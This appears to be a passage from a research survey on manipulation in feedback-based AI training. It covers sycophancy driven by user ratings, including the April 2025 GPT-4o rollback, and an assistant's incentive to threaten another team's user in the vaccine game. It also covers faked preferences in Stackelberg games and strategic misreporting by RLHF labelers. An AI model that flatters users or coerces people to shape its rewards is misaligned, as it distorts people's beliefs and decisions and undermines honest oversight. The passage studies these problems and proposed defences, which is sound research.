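Meta's later system for AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger relies less on users' reactions, although its goal is still engagement. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) took their main reward from trained annotators. They predicted whether users would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation, but used these predictions only to select training examples. They say that how to use such signals effectively in reinforcement learning is still an open question.

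There is also evidence that users give good ratings to conversations that may harm them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used automated classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for cases where the assistant might distort someone's beliefs, or where the person handed over moral judgements or important personal decisions. The most common severe cases involved the potential to distort beliefs, and these made up fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

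In a separate sample of over 500,000 rated interactions, interactions with moderate or severe potential for any of these harms received a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. So did those in which users had visibly adopted a false belief. The share was well below average when users had acted on the assistant's advice in ways that went against their values, often with signs of regret. Users seem to give lower ratings when they notice the harm, as the theory of partial observation predicts. But the ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a different answer.

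Studies that give participants different chatbots get closer to answering that. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated a sycophantic model's answers as better than a non-sycophantic model's, trusted the sycophantic model more and were more likely to want to use it again. They were also less willing to repair the conflict they had discussed. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), only 7 of 24 participants noticed and could describe the difference between a more and a less sycophantic chatbot. One blamed their poor performance with the more sycophantic chatbot on their own uninformed questions.

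Ordinary preference data only weakly favour flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked three datasets of human comparisons. In Chatbot Arena, where the public votes on answers, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one 28% of the time, less agreeable 20% of the time and equally agreeable the rest of the time. The gap was similar in a dataset from Anthropic and almost zero in Community Alignment, which collects judgements from annotators in five countries. Much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right.

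For mistaken moral or interpersonal claims, however, the gap was 23 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and −2 in Community Alignment, so the source of the feedback matters. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. On synthetic prompts designed to elicit disempowering responses, selecting the answers it scored highest changed the rate of such responses little. The preference model is therefore safer than raw user ratings in this respect, but it doesn't correct the problem.

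### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and the company changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

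The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Before the release, some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. But OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy, its other evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI released the update and later called that the wrong decision. The user trial was a poor safeguard against sycophancy because it measured ratings, preferences and usage, which should all improve if a model has learned to please users in the moment.

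OpenAI's account is the best-known evidence that user ratings can contribute to sycophancy in a major product, but it doesn't isolate their effect. The company called its explanation an early assessment and said several changes may have combined to cause the problem. It didn't report training a version without the thumbs signal. It also reported no sign that the model had singled out vulnerable users, which the simulated therapist did.

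### Influencing another assistant's user

When several assistants learn from different people, one assistant may benefit from changing what another learns. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022), in *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios*, illustrate this with two teams, each made up of a person and an assistant. The assistants can make either 90 vaccines of one type or 50 of each of two types. Each person knows how much they value the two types, but their assistant has to learn it from what they say. A team's reward is

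θ × (number of type 1) + (1 − θ) × (number of type 2)

where θ is the weight that its human member puts on type 1.

Suppose θ is 0.8 for the first team and 0.2 for the second. Ninety vaccines of type 1 are worth 72 to the first team, while 50 of each type are worth 50. The first assistant can threaten to destroy all the vaccines unless the second person asks for type 1. The second person's best response is to give in, so the second assistant learns the wrong preference from its own user.

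Ward and colleagues represent the game with a causal diagram. Solid arrows show which variables depend on which, and dashed arrows show what each player observes. Red arrows mark the first assistant's incentive to threaten the second person. The first assistant has this incentive because the second person's statement determines what the second assistant learns, and therefore what it makes.

The proposed solution is the Shared Value Prior, a built-in assumption that people want similar things. In the game, each assistant assumes that the two values of θ differ by less than 1/18. If the two people then name different types, one θ must be above 1/2 and the other below, so the higher one is less than 1/2 + 1/18 = 5/9. At 5/9, 90 vaccines of the preferred type are worth 50, the same as 50 of each, so below 5/9, 50 of each is better for both teams.

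An honest answer from the second person therefore helps the first assistant understand its own user, and a threat would destroy that information. A second version of the diagram replaces the red arrows with blue ones, which mark an incentive to observe the second person and respond.

Ward and colleagues argue that developers would adopt the prior out of self-interest, because it gives their assistants more information. This argument is convincing only if the assumption is true. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, an assistant using the prior would wrongly settle for 50 of each, and its team would score 22 points less than it would with a successful threat. Developers therefore have the strongest incentive to drop the prior where people's interests conflict most.

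The researchers list other weaknesses. Influencing someone may be worth more than learning from them, and some forms of manipulation produce information. An assistant might even interrogate the other team's user to extract as much information as possible. In a comment on Ward's 2022 post of the same title on the AI Alignment Forum, Rohin Shah called the prior a temporary solution at best. Once an assistant has learned all it can about its reward, it gains nothing more from watching the other person, so the incentive to manipulate them returns.

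## Followers who fake their preferences in Stackelberg games

An assistant may try to influence the person it learns from, as in the vaccine game, but that person can also choose their answers to influence what the assistant learns. Stackelberg games are a simple setting for studying this. In the simulation by Bergerault and colleagues, for example, the rangers learned the poachers' payoffs by trying different patrols and watching how the poachers responded.

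This works if the follower plays a best response each time. But a follower that expects to meet the leader again may accept a lower payoff now to mislead the leader about its preferences.

### A game in which lying pays

In this made-up game, the leader commits to U or D, and the follower sees the commitment and replies with l or r.

| Choices | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
|---|---|---|
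| U, l | 3 | 1 |
| U, r | 0 | 0 |
| D, l | 0 | 0 |
| D, r | 2 | 3 |

An honest follower replies to U with l and to D with r, so the leader commits to U, and the leader gets 3 and the follower gets 1. If the follower instead always plays r, the leader finds that it gets 0 from U and 2 from D. It therefore commits to D, and the follower gets 3. The follower loses 1 point by lying each time the leader tries U, but loses nothing once the leader has settled on D, because r is the honest reply to D.

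The leader can also commit to a mixture, playing U with probability p. The follower sees p but not which action the leader will draw. An honest follower replies l if p is at least 3/4, which gives the leader 3p, so U alone is still the leader's best commitment. Against a follower who always plays r, the leader gets 2(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of 2 when p is 0.

The leader can't detect the lie by trying mixed strategies either. A follower who really got 1 from r and 0 from l, whatever the leader did, would respond to every commitment as the lying follower does, so the leader can't tell the two apart however many responses it sees.

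A leader who guessed the follower's true preferences could commit to U permanently. The follower's best reply would then be l, and it would gain nothing by lying. But committing to U earns the leader 0 against a follower who really prefers r, so the leader has to consider how common each kind of follower is.

### Imitating another type

Gan, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games*, study a leader who does not know which of several types the follower is. Each type has its own payoffs, and the leader knows the possible types and how likely each one is. A deceptive follower picks another type and behaves like it throughout.

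In their example, rangers can patrol one of two areas at a time, and a poacher raids one of them. The rangers get about 1 for stopping a raid and −1 for missing one. A poacher who is caught loses 1. The poacher is equally likely to be type A or type B. Type A gains 3 from a successful raid on area 1 but only 1/3 on area 2, while type B gains 1 on either area.

If the rangers know the poacher is type A, they should patrol area 1 three-quarters of the time, which leaves the poacher with an average payoff of 0. Against type B, they should split their time evenly. A type A poacher therefore acts like type B so that the rangers split their time evenly, then raids area 1 for an average payoff of 1.

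The proposed defence is for the leader to announce a policy in advance, stating what it will do for each type it might infer. Here the rangers keep both patrol plans but shift the even split very slightly towards area 1, so that a real type B raids area 2. An imitator then has to raid area 2 too and averages −1/3, worse than the 0 it gets by being honest. The rangers average 0.2475, compared with 0 if they use the best single plan against everyone.

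This works only if the imitator has to keep pretending after the rangers have finished learning. If it could stop, it would raid area 1 under the even split and average 1 again. Gan and colleagues leave that case to future work.

In the two-by-two game, the follower has no reason to stop faking unless the leader makes faking less rewarding. Suppose 80% of followers have the payoffs in the table and 20% really do always prefer r. A leader that takes responses at face value plays D against everyone and gets 2. It could instead announce that it will play U against followers who reply to U with l, and that against followers who always play r it will play U two-thirds of the time and D one-third. Faking then earns a follower from the first group 3 × 1/3 = 1, the same as honesty. If followers are honest when the two payoffs are equal, the leader gets 3 from the first group and 2/3 from the second,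 or 2.53 on average.

This policy makes the leader deliberately play badly against followers who really prefer r, when it could have got a payoff of 2 from them. So the policy is worthwhile only if more than 4/7 of followers have the payoffs in the table.

Finding the best policy is hard in general. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee much more than 1/k of the best policy's payoff, where k is the number of types. The problem is tractable when there are few types, or when the leader can randomise over the outcomes it assigns to each type and must make honesty every type's best choice.

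How much a leader loses by ignoring deception varies widely between games. Gan and colleagues construct a game in which a leader who ignores deception gets almost nothing and one who plans for it gets a payoff of 0.5. In randomly generated games, a leader who ignored deception usually did nearly as well against deceptive followers as against honest ones, but the losses were larger when there were more possible follower types.

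Some lies help the leader as well as the follower. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a follower who pretends to value mutual cooperation persuades the leader to cooperate, and both do better than if they had both defected. The follower must again keep acting on its faked preferences after the leader commits, although its true preferences favor defecting.

### Inventing any payoffs at all

In *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020) study which outcomes a follower can bring about when it can invent any payoffs instead of choosing from a list of types. They prove that the follower can bring about an outcome exactly when that outcome gives the leader at least its maximin payoff, the most the leader can guarantee itself however the follower responds.

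In the two-by-two game, playing U with probability p guarantees the leader the smaller of 3p and 2(1 − p). This guarantee is highest at p = 0.4, where both are 1.2. The outcome (D, r) gives the leader 2, which is more than 1.2, so the follower can bring it about. No other lie could do better for the follower than always playing r, because (D, r) is also its favourite outcome.

The limit matters when the follower wants an outcome that is worse for the leader. Suppose the follower gets 10 instead of 0 from U and r. An honest follower now always replies r, so the leader commits to D and the follower gets 3. The follower can do better by replying l when the leader plays U less than 40% of the time and r otherwise, which is roughly the opposite of what the leader wants. The leader's best option is then to play U exactly 40% of the time. If the follower replies r, the leader gets 1.2 on average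 and the follower gets 5.8.

At exactly 40%, the fake payoffs make l and r equally good replies, and the leader gets 1.2 from either, so it may expect l. The follower can avoid this by moving the threshold to 39%. The leader then strictly prefers the outcome with r, and the follower averages 5.73. Birmpas and colleagues show that a follower can generally compute such near-optimal fake payoffs in polynomial time, as long as the leader has a single best action against each reply.

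Checking whether the responses fit any fixed set of payoffs doesn't protect the leader. The check would catch some fakes. In a two-by-two game, a follower with fixed payoffs changes its reply at most once as p rises from 0 to 1, so one that replied r, then l, then r again would fail. But Birmpas and colleagues prove that the follower can bring about the same outcomes with responses that fit a set of payoffs as it can with arbitrary responses.

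### Manipulating without knowing the leader's payoffs

Working out the 40% threshold required knowing the leader's payoffs. In *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2023) show that a follower can start without this knowledge if it can test how the leader reacts to different fake payoffs. The number of tests and the computing time both grow only polynomially with the size of the problem.

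In the example, the follower could open an account that replies l when the leader plays U less often than some threshold, and r when it plays U more often. The leader then does best by playing U just less often than the threshold if the threshold is above 40%, and just more often if it is below 40%. The follower can try a new threshold with each account and narrow the range until it finds 40%.

The leader must treat each account as a new person and commit to the strategy that is best for the leader given the payoffs that account appears to have. Chen and colleagues argue that this is realistic on online platforms, where accounts are easy to create. A leader who could link the accounts would notice that the same follower kept changing its preferences.

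A follower can also mislead a leader that doesn't model it. *Decentralized Online Learning in General-Sum Stackelberg Games* (Yu and Chen, 2024) studies a leader that uses a no-regret algorithm, whose average reward approaches that of the best single action in hindsight. The leader sees only its own noisy rewards and increasingly chooses whichever action has given it the highest rewards.

| Choices | Leader's reward | Follower's reward |
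|---|---|---|
| a₁, b₁ | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| a₁, b₂ | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| a₂, b₁ | 0.2 | 1 |
| a₂, b₂ | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The follower's honest reply is always b₁, so the leader learns to play a₁ and the follower gets 0.1. If the follower replies to a₁ with b₂ instead, the leader gets only 0.1 from a₁ but still gets 0.2 from a₂. The leader then learns to play a₂, and the follower gets 1. By lying, the follower loses just 0.05 each time the leader tries a₁.

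Yu and Chen simulated a game with five actions per player and random rewards between 0 and 1. A follower that knew both players' rewards earned about 0.22 more per round by manipulating than by replying honestly. In another experiment, it had to learn the leader's rewards from noisy observations and gained about 0.3.

Yu and Chen also argue that a follower who sees only its own rewards can't manipulate the leader and should reply honestly. This seems too strong, because such a follower still sees the leader's actions and could play b₂ against a₁ for a while to see whether the leader moves to a₂. Chen and colleagues' follower learns through similar experiments, although it also benefits from using many identities.

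In all of these models, a single follower supplies every response the leader learns from, whereas a labeler in RLHF usually supplies only part of the data used to train a shared policy. The evidence also comes from proofs and simulations, which can't measure how often real people would lie this way.

### Reacting slowly to an impatient follower

A follower who fakes preferences gives something up now for a later gain, so faking appeals less to an impatient follower. Suppose the follower values a payoff n rounds away at γⁿ times its present value. In the two-by-two game, let the leader play U for n rounds and then switch to D permanently only if the follower has replied r every time. A faker gets 0 for n rounds and 3 per round after that, while an honest follower gets 1 throughout. Faking is the better choice only if 3γⁿ is greater than 1. Making honesty better therefore takes eleven test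 rounds when γ = 0.9 and 110 when γ = 0.99.

Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, turn this into a general defence. The leader waits D rounds before using any response. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, a lie can then improve the follower's future by at most

γ^D / (1 − γ)

in present value, so the follower won't give up more than that to tell it. To keep this below 0.1, the leader needs a delay of 44 rounds if γ is 0.9 and 688 rounds if γ is 0.99.

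The follower can still tell small lies, so the leader's learning algorithm must tolerate slightly wrong responses. Waiting also slows learning. The simplest method runs D copies of the algorithm in turn, which can multiply the leader's total loss by D. Haghtalab and colleagues reduce this loss by processing responses in batches. In a security game with n targets, the loss over T rounds grows roughly as n × (log T + 1/(1 − γ)), so the follower's patience adds to the loss instead of multiplying it. For security games and pricing, they also give versions that work when the leader doesn't know γ. But the required delay grows without limit as γ approaches 1, so the method gives no protection against a follower who values the future as much as the present.

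### Patient followers

Pricing gives a well-known reason for pessimism about patient followers. Suppose a buyer is equally likely to value an item at 8, 35 or 96. The best fixed price is 96, which earns an average of 32 per round. If the seller instead asks for 96 in the first of two rounds and drops to 35 after a refusal, a buyer who values the item at 96 will refuse on purpose, because they gain 61 by waiting and nothing by accepting. The seller then earns an average of about 23 over the two rounds, compared with 64 from charging 96 in both.

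This is an instance of the No Learning Theorem from Albert, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* Against a patient, strategic buyer with a fixed value, no pricing policy that responds to past purchases earns more than the best fixed price.

Albert and colleagues argue that pricing is unusual. They give a condition under which learning helps a leader who can commit to a plan for the whole game. Some group of follower types must respond to the leader's best fixed commitment differently from all other types, and the leader must prefer a different commitment against that group. Pricing does not meet this condition because, at the best fixed price, some buyer is always indifferent between buying and not buying.

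The two-by-two game with 80% ordinary followers passes this test. Its best fixed commitment, U, earns 2.4 on average, and the two kinds of follower respond to it differently. The leader can announce that it will play U for most of the game and then switch to D against anyone who has always replied r. A patient faker gives up 1 in every early round and gains 2 in every late one, so it gains nothing overall by faking if the late phase is at most a third of the game. If the leader uses the full third, it averages 2.53, the same as under the menu, because in both cases followers who always play r face D one-third of the time.

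Albert and colleagues prove that when the condition holds and the game is long enough, some learning policy beats the best fixed commitment. In randomly generated games, the chance that the condition holds approaches 1 as the number of types grows. However, the improvement may be tiny. In their proof, the leader waits until the final round to use what it has learned, so that followers lose more than they gain by imitating another type.

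In *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design*, Güçlü, Bose and Başar (2026) instead ask how much harm a follower can do if it can depart from honest play only to a limited extent. In a simple case of their model, two players contribute towards a target that only the follower knows. Each is penalised for its own contribution, and both are penalised if the total misses the target. The leader contributes a fifth of what it believes the target is. The follower wants the leader to supply the whole amount, so it wants the leader to believe that the target is five times its true size. To suggest a higher target, the follower must contribute more now than it would like.

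Let C be the follower's budget, which limits the total of its squared departures from honest play, up to a constant. The leader's extra cost over T rounds, compared with knowing the target, then grows in proportion to

the larger of log T and min(C, T)

The extra loss per round shrinks towards zero if the budget is fixed, but not if it grows in proportion to T. Güçlü and colleagues prove that no method of estimating the target can improve on this rate in the worst case, and that a simple method achieves it. But the rule that turns the leader's estimate into a contribution is fixed, so the result doesn't rule out defences that change that rule.

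Even in this model, some manipulation can help the leader. Güçlü and colleagues give an example in which the leader's estimates are biased and a small amount of manipulation partly cancels the bias, which lowers the leader's cost. With a larger budget, the follower's manipulation starts to hurt the leader.

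## Labelers who misreport to steer a shared policy

When many labelers train the same policy, each is more like a voter than like the lone follower in a Stackelberg game. Each labeler can try to influence the policy, but it also depends on the other labelers' answers.

### Pooled comparisons as an election

Developers usually pool the comparisons and ignore who made them, so the way the reward is fitted determines how disagreements between labelers are resolved. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that when labelers compare all pairs of responses equally often and the data are unlimited, the Bradley-Terry reward ranks responses by their Borda count, the share of comparisons that each response wins against all the others. In an election, the Borda count gives a candidate one point for every rival that a voter ranks lower.

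Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Its users say whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of users come from richer families and would rather see something else, the information loses 80% of its comparisons and gets a low reward. Suppose reading it is worth −1 point to each richer student and 20 points to each poorer one. The average value is then 3.2 points per student, but the comparisons record only which response each student prefers, not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from such data.

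The Borda count also gives labelers a reason to lie. Suppose three labelers compare four responses. Two rank them A, B, C, D, and the third ranks them B, A, C, D. Each response takes part in nine comparisons.

| Response | Wins if everyone is honest | Wins if the third labeler reports B, C, D, A |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 6 |
| B | 7 | 7 |
| C | 3 | 4 |
| D | 0 | 1 |

The third labeler gets B the highest reward by pretending that A, really their second choice, is the worst of the four. The lie also helps C and D, but they are too far behind for that to matter. If A and B were the only responses, the third labeler would gain nothing by lying.

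Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that gives each response a range of scores instead of one. They tried it on a dataset in which some labelers judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. One version attributed 53% of the variation in scores to the responses, compared with 89% when they trained it only on the helpfulness judgements and 77% when they trained it only on the harmlessness judgements. Such a model can show that labelers disagree about A, but not whether the third labeler reported a real preference.

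The third labeler's lie works because the developer trains a policy to pick the response with the highest reward. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that instead chooses between two responses at random, with the probabilities that the pooled reward predicts. The paper proves that pooled RLHF is strategyproof for such a model if labelers who vote honestly always pick the response they prefer. In effect, the model draws a labeler at random and follows their vote. A labeler who prefers A but votes for C would then make the model choose C more often when it picks between the two. The proof assumes that the model faces the same mix of choices as the labelers did, and that people's rewards are weighted sums of known features. The drawback is that when two out of three labelers prefer A to B,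 the model still answers B a third of the time.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes collecting feedback as a mechanism design problem, in which the developer chooses incentives, samples and voting rules knowing that people may try to manipulate them.

### A model of strategic labelers

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, analyse this problem for a developer who keeps each labeler's data separate. There are k labelers, and labeler i's reward for a response y to a prompt x is

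rᵢ(x, y) = wᵢ · φ(x, y)

where φ(x, y) lists d features of the response, such as its length and politeness, and wᵢ lists the weights that labeler i puts on them. The developer chooses n comparisons for each labeler in advance, so labelers control only their answers.

A dishonest labeler picks false weights and answers every comparison as a person with those weights would, including the usual Bradley-Terry noise. Any number of labelers may do this, whereas a corruption model would limit the share of false data. Under a strategyproof algorithm, a labeler can never get a policy with a higher average true reward by using false weights. An algorithm is ε-strategyproof, or approximately strategyproof, if no labeler can gain more than ε by doing so.

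In their simplest example, two labelers have true weights of (1, 0) and (0, 1). The policy can choose option a, with features (1/2, 1/2), or option b, with features (3/4, 0).

| | Option a | Option b |
|---|---|---|
| Labeler 1, true weights (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Labeler 2, true weights (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0 |
| True total | 1 | 0.75 |
| Labeler 1, reported weights (1, −1) | 0 | 0.75 |
| Total with the false report | 0.5 | 0.75 |

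An algorithm that maximises total reward picks *a* if both labelers are honest. If labeler 1 pretends to dislike the second feature, the algorithm picks *b*. Labeler 1 gains 0.25 and labeler 2 loses 0.5, so the true total falls from 1 to 0.75.

This lie would be hard to spot because it makes labeler 1's preference look stronger without reversing it. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, labeler 1 chooses b over a in 56% of comparisons when honest and in 68% when lying.

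Algorithms designed for labelers who disagree have the same weakness. MaxMin-RLHF chooses the policy with the highest value to its worst-off labeler. Suppose labeler 2's weights are (1/2, 1/2), which makes a worth 0.5 to them and b worth 0.375. If both labelers report honestly, the algorithm chooses a, which is worth 0.5 to each. If labeler 1 again reports (1, −1), a appears to be worth nothing to labeler 1, and the algorithm chooses b instead.

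Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a single lying labeler can destroy almost all of the labelers' total welfare. In their construction with eleven labelers, ten get about 0.1 each from option a and nothing from option b, while the eleventh gets nothing from a and 0.01 from b. Option b also has a lot of a feature that nobody values. If the eleventh labeler claims to care only about that feature, b's apparent total rises to just above a's, so the policy picks b and the true total falls from about 1 to 0.01. Limiting the size of the weights wouldn't prevent this, because the false weights are no larger than the eleventh labeler's true ones.

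### The cost of making honesty safe

The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s, explains why such lies are hard to prevent. It covers rules that pick one winner from voters' rankings without using chance. If voters may hold any ranking and at least three options can win, then either one voter is a dictator, whose favourite always wins, or some voter can sometimes gain by lying. With only two options, a majority vote is strategyproof, because voting for the option you like less never helps the one you prefer.

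A dictatorship is also strategyproof, because the dictator gets their favourite by naming it and nobody else has any influence. But it can be very bad for the others, and Kleine Buening and colleagues use this to prove a limit on every strategyproof RLHF algorithm.

Suppose each of k labelers gets utility 1 from their favourite option, almost 1 from their second choice and almost nothing from the rest. Labeler 1 ranks a₁ first and a₂ second. Everyone else ranks a₂ first and a₁ last. If labeler 1 is a dictator, the algorithm picks a₁ and total utility is about 1, whereas a₂ would have given almost k.

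An algorithm that always achieved more than 1/k of the best total welfare therefore couldn't be a dictatorship. It would also have to let at least three options win, because when all the labelers agree, it must choose one of the two options they value. The theorem then implies that some labeler could gain by lying. So no strategyproof algorithm can guarantee more than 1/k of the best total welfare, which is a tenth for ten labelers.

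Randomizing the rule doesn't help in the worst case. Gibbard showed in 1978 that any strategyproof randomized rule is a lottery over rules that let a single voter decide and rules that choose between two fixed options. Suppose each labeler has a different favourite, but they all share a second choice that is worth almost as much to them. A rule that lets one labeler decide would never pick this compromise. If the compromise could be any of a thousand options, a rule limited in advance to two of them would almost certainly miss it too.

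When rewards can't be negative, a developer can reach 1/k on average by picking one labeler at random and doing what they want. In the worst case, no strategyproof algorithm does better than this. We can infer little from this about ordinary groups of labelers, whose favourites often overlap, but a better guarantee requires some restriction on what people want or on what the policy can do.

### Taking the median of separate rewards

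Kleine Buening and colleagues' algorithm, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates), relies on such a restriction. It first fits a separate set of weights to each labeler's comparisons. It then builds a confidence set around each estimate, containing all the weights reasonably consistent with that labeler's answers. It takes one candidate from each set, computes the median weight on each feature, and repeats this for every combination of candidates. It scores each policy by its value under the least favourable of these medians and returns the policy with the highest score.

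Suppose three labelers' weights on one feature are 1, 2 and 9. The mean is 4 and the median is 2. If the third labeler reports 90 instead of 9, the mean rises to 31 but the median stays at 2. The median changes only if the middle labeler changes their report or another labeler's report moves to the other side of it. The third labeler could lower the median to 1 by reporting 0, but that would move it further from the 9 they want.

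If each estimate could be off by 1.5 in either direction, the true median could be as low as 0.5 (the middle value of −0.5, 0.5 and 7.5) or as high as 3.5 (the middle value of 2.5, 3.5 and 10.5). Every value in that range is positive, so the algorithm favours responses with the feature. If the range had run from −0.5 to 3.5, adding the feature could have done harm, and the algorithm would have left it out.

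Exaggeration can still move the median. The first labeler, whose true weight is 1, could raise it from 2 to 9 by reporting 100. Whether this helps the labeler depends on how the larger median affects the policy.

### Features that the policy can set independently

Kleine Buening and colleagues make the larger number useless by assuming that the average feature values policies can achieve form a hyperrectangle, a box with one dimension for each feature. If average politeness and average detail can each range from 0 to 1, every combination of the two must be achievable by some policy, including the most polite answers with the least detail.

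The best policy then sets each feature to its maximum if the median weight is positive and to its minimum if it is negative. The size of the weight doesn't matter, so the first labeler gains nothing by raising the median from 2 to 9. A labeler who likes a feature could change the policy only by pretending to dislike it, and that change would make the outcome worse for them.

The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem doesn't apply to the algorithm because it replaces one choice among many policies with a separate majority vote on each feature, with two possible results, and because labelers can't hold every possible ranking. For example, someone who likes both politeness and detail can't prefer polite answers without detail to polite answers with it. Economists have long studied such rules, called generalized median voter schemes. Wojtowicz and colleagues develop a version that takes a vote on each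 question the model faces instead of on each feature.

The protection can fail when each option combines several features. Suppose a policy must choose between the earlier options, a with features (1/2, 1/2) and b with (3/4, 0), and three labelers have weights of (2, 0.6), (1, 0.2) and (1, 1.5). The median weights are 1 and 0.6, which make a worth 0.8 and b worth 0.75, so the algorithm picks a. The first labeler prefers b, which is worth 1.5 to them against 1.3 for a. If they report a weight of 0 on the second feature, its median drops to 0.2 and the value of a drops to 0.6. The algorithm then picks b, and the total true value to the three labelers falls from 3.15 to 3.

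The assumption seems reasonable for style, since a chatbot can use more or fewer headings whether or not it is formal. It is less plausible for length and completeness, or for caution and helpfulness on a dangerous request, because an answer can't both refuse to give instructions and give them in full. Labelers are likely to disagree most about trade-offs like these, so the assumption may fail where the incentive to lie is strongest.

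The KL penalty in standard RLHF causes another difficulty because it keeps the policy from going to extremes, so how far the policy goes depends on the size of the weight. Suppose a response either has a feature worth 1 unit or lacks it, the reference policy includes the feature half the time, and the penalty coefficient τ is 1. With a median weight of 2, the policy includes the feature 88% of the time, and with a median of 9, more than 99.9% of the time. If the labeler with a weight of 1 cares about the responses and not about the penalty, they have a reason to report 100 to raise the median.

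### How much data the guarantees need

If the developer could see each labeler's chosen weights directly, the algorithm would be exactly strategyproof under the hyperrectangle assumption. But the algorithm has to estimate the weights from noisy answers, and an error might make a small positive weight negative. A labeler whose true weight is 0.1, estimated to within 0.2, might therefore prefer to answer as if the weight were 1.

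Kleine Buening and colleagues show that with probability at least 1 − δ, labeler i can gain no more from lying than

constant × κᵢ × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

The possible gain shrinks as the number of comparisons n grows, and halving the bound takes four times as many comparisons. The factor κᵢ measures how poorly labeler i's comparisons cover the policy they cover worst. Suppose there is a single feature, and the two responses differ on it by 1 unit in every comparison. If they differed in only one comparison out of a hundred, κᵢ would be ten times larger, and the same guarantee would need a hundred times as many comparisons.

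Covering the best policy is usually enough for a single agent, but guaranteeing honesty whatever the other labelers report requires broader coverage. Those reports could push the algorithm towards almost any policy, and if a labeler's comparisons revealed little about that policy, errors in estimating its value could make honest answers a bad choice. A weaker guarantee, that honesty is best when everybody else is honest, needs coverage only of the policy that honest answers produce.

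The remaining incentive to exaggerate does little harm. A labeler whose best strategy doesn't depend on what the others do will still report the correct sign for each weight, and a larger weight with the right sign makes errors less likely. Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore prove the same bound on lost welfare for honest labelers and for labelers who use such a strategy. Compared with the best policy, the loss in average welfare is at most

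constant × √(d log(k/δ) / k) + constant × k × C × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

where C measures how well the labelers' data cover the best policy, taking the labeler with the worst coverage.

The term with k in the denominator is the loss from using a median when welfare depends on the mean, and it shrinks as more labelers take part. The term with n is the loss from estimation errors, and it grows with the number of labelers. If that number doubles, each labeler must make four times as many comparisons to keep this term the same, ignoring logarithms, so the total rises eightfold. For 40 labelers and ten features, k√(d/n) falls to 1 only when each labeler has made 16,000 comparisons.

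The proof assumes that labelers' weights are independent draws from a distribution in which extreme values are rare. For the median to approach the mean as labelers are added, the distribution must also have the same median and mean, as a symmetric one does. The Pell Grant example fails this condition. If 80% of students put a weight of −1 on the information and 20% put a weight of 20 on it, the mean is 3.2 and the median is −1. The algorithm would leave the information out however many students it asked, because the median ignores how strongly the 20% favor including it, even when they report truthfully.

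### Demonstrators who exaggerate

People can distort demonstrations as well as comparisons. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) study a robot that helps several people without knowing their rewards. In the case they analyse most closely, each person first does some work while the robot watches. The robot then infers each person's rewards and acts to maximise the sum. Fickinger and colleagues treat each demonstration as a vote and apply Gibbard's 1978 theorem.

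They also show that a useful lie is easy to compute. A common method of learning from demonstrations finds a reward whose policy matches the average features of everything the robot saw. Suppose two people share a robot, and one wants it to spend 60% of its time in the garden. The other demonstrates 20%. If the first person honestly demonstrates 60%, the robot settles on 40%. To get 60%, they should demonstrate

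2 × 60% − 20% = 100%

Finding the best lie is harder when there are many features and the environment is complicated, but a computer can still do it in polynomial time. Developers therefore can't rely on computational difficulty to prevent manipulation.

Fickinger and colleagues look for a remedy in the direct benefit people get from the work they demonstrate. If the first person spends all day in the garden to influence the robot, their other work doesn't get done. Let β be how much a person cares about the direct results of their own work relative to what the robot does later. For a single action with whole-number rewards from 0 to M, a person who demonstrates dishonestly gives up at least one point of reward, which is a loss of at least β. The robot's response can be worth at most M to them. If β is greater than M, lying never benefits them, whatever rule the robot uses to combine the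 demonstrations.

People also have less reason to misreport when the shared outcome matters less to them relative to their own choices. In a vote with three voters and three options, making people's own choices count as much as the group's reduces the share of preferences that can make lying worthwhile from a third to a ninth. In a simulated grid world, however, the strategic person became honest only when β, the weight on their own work relative to the robot's, was above about 100.

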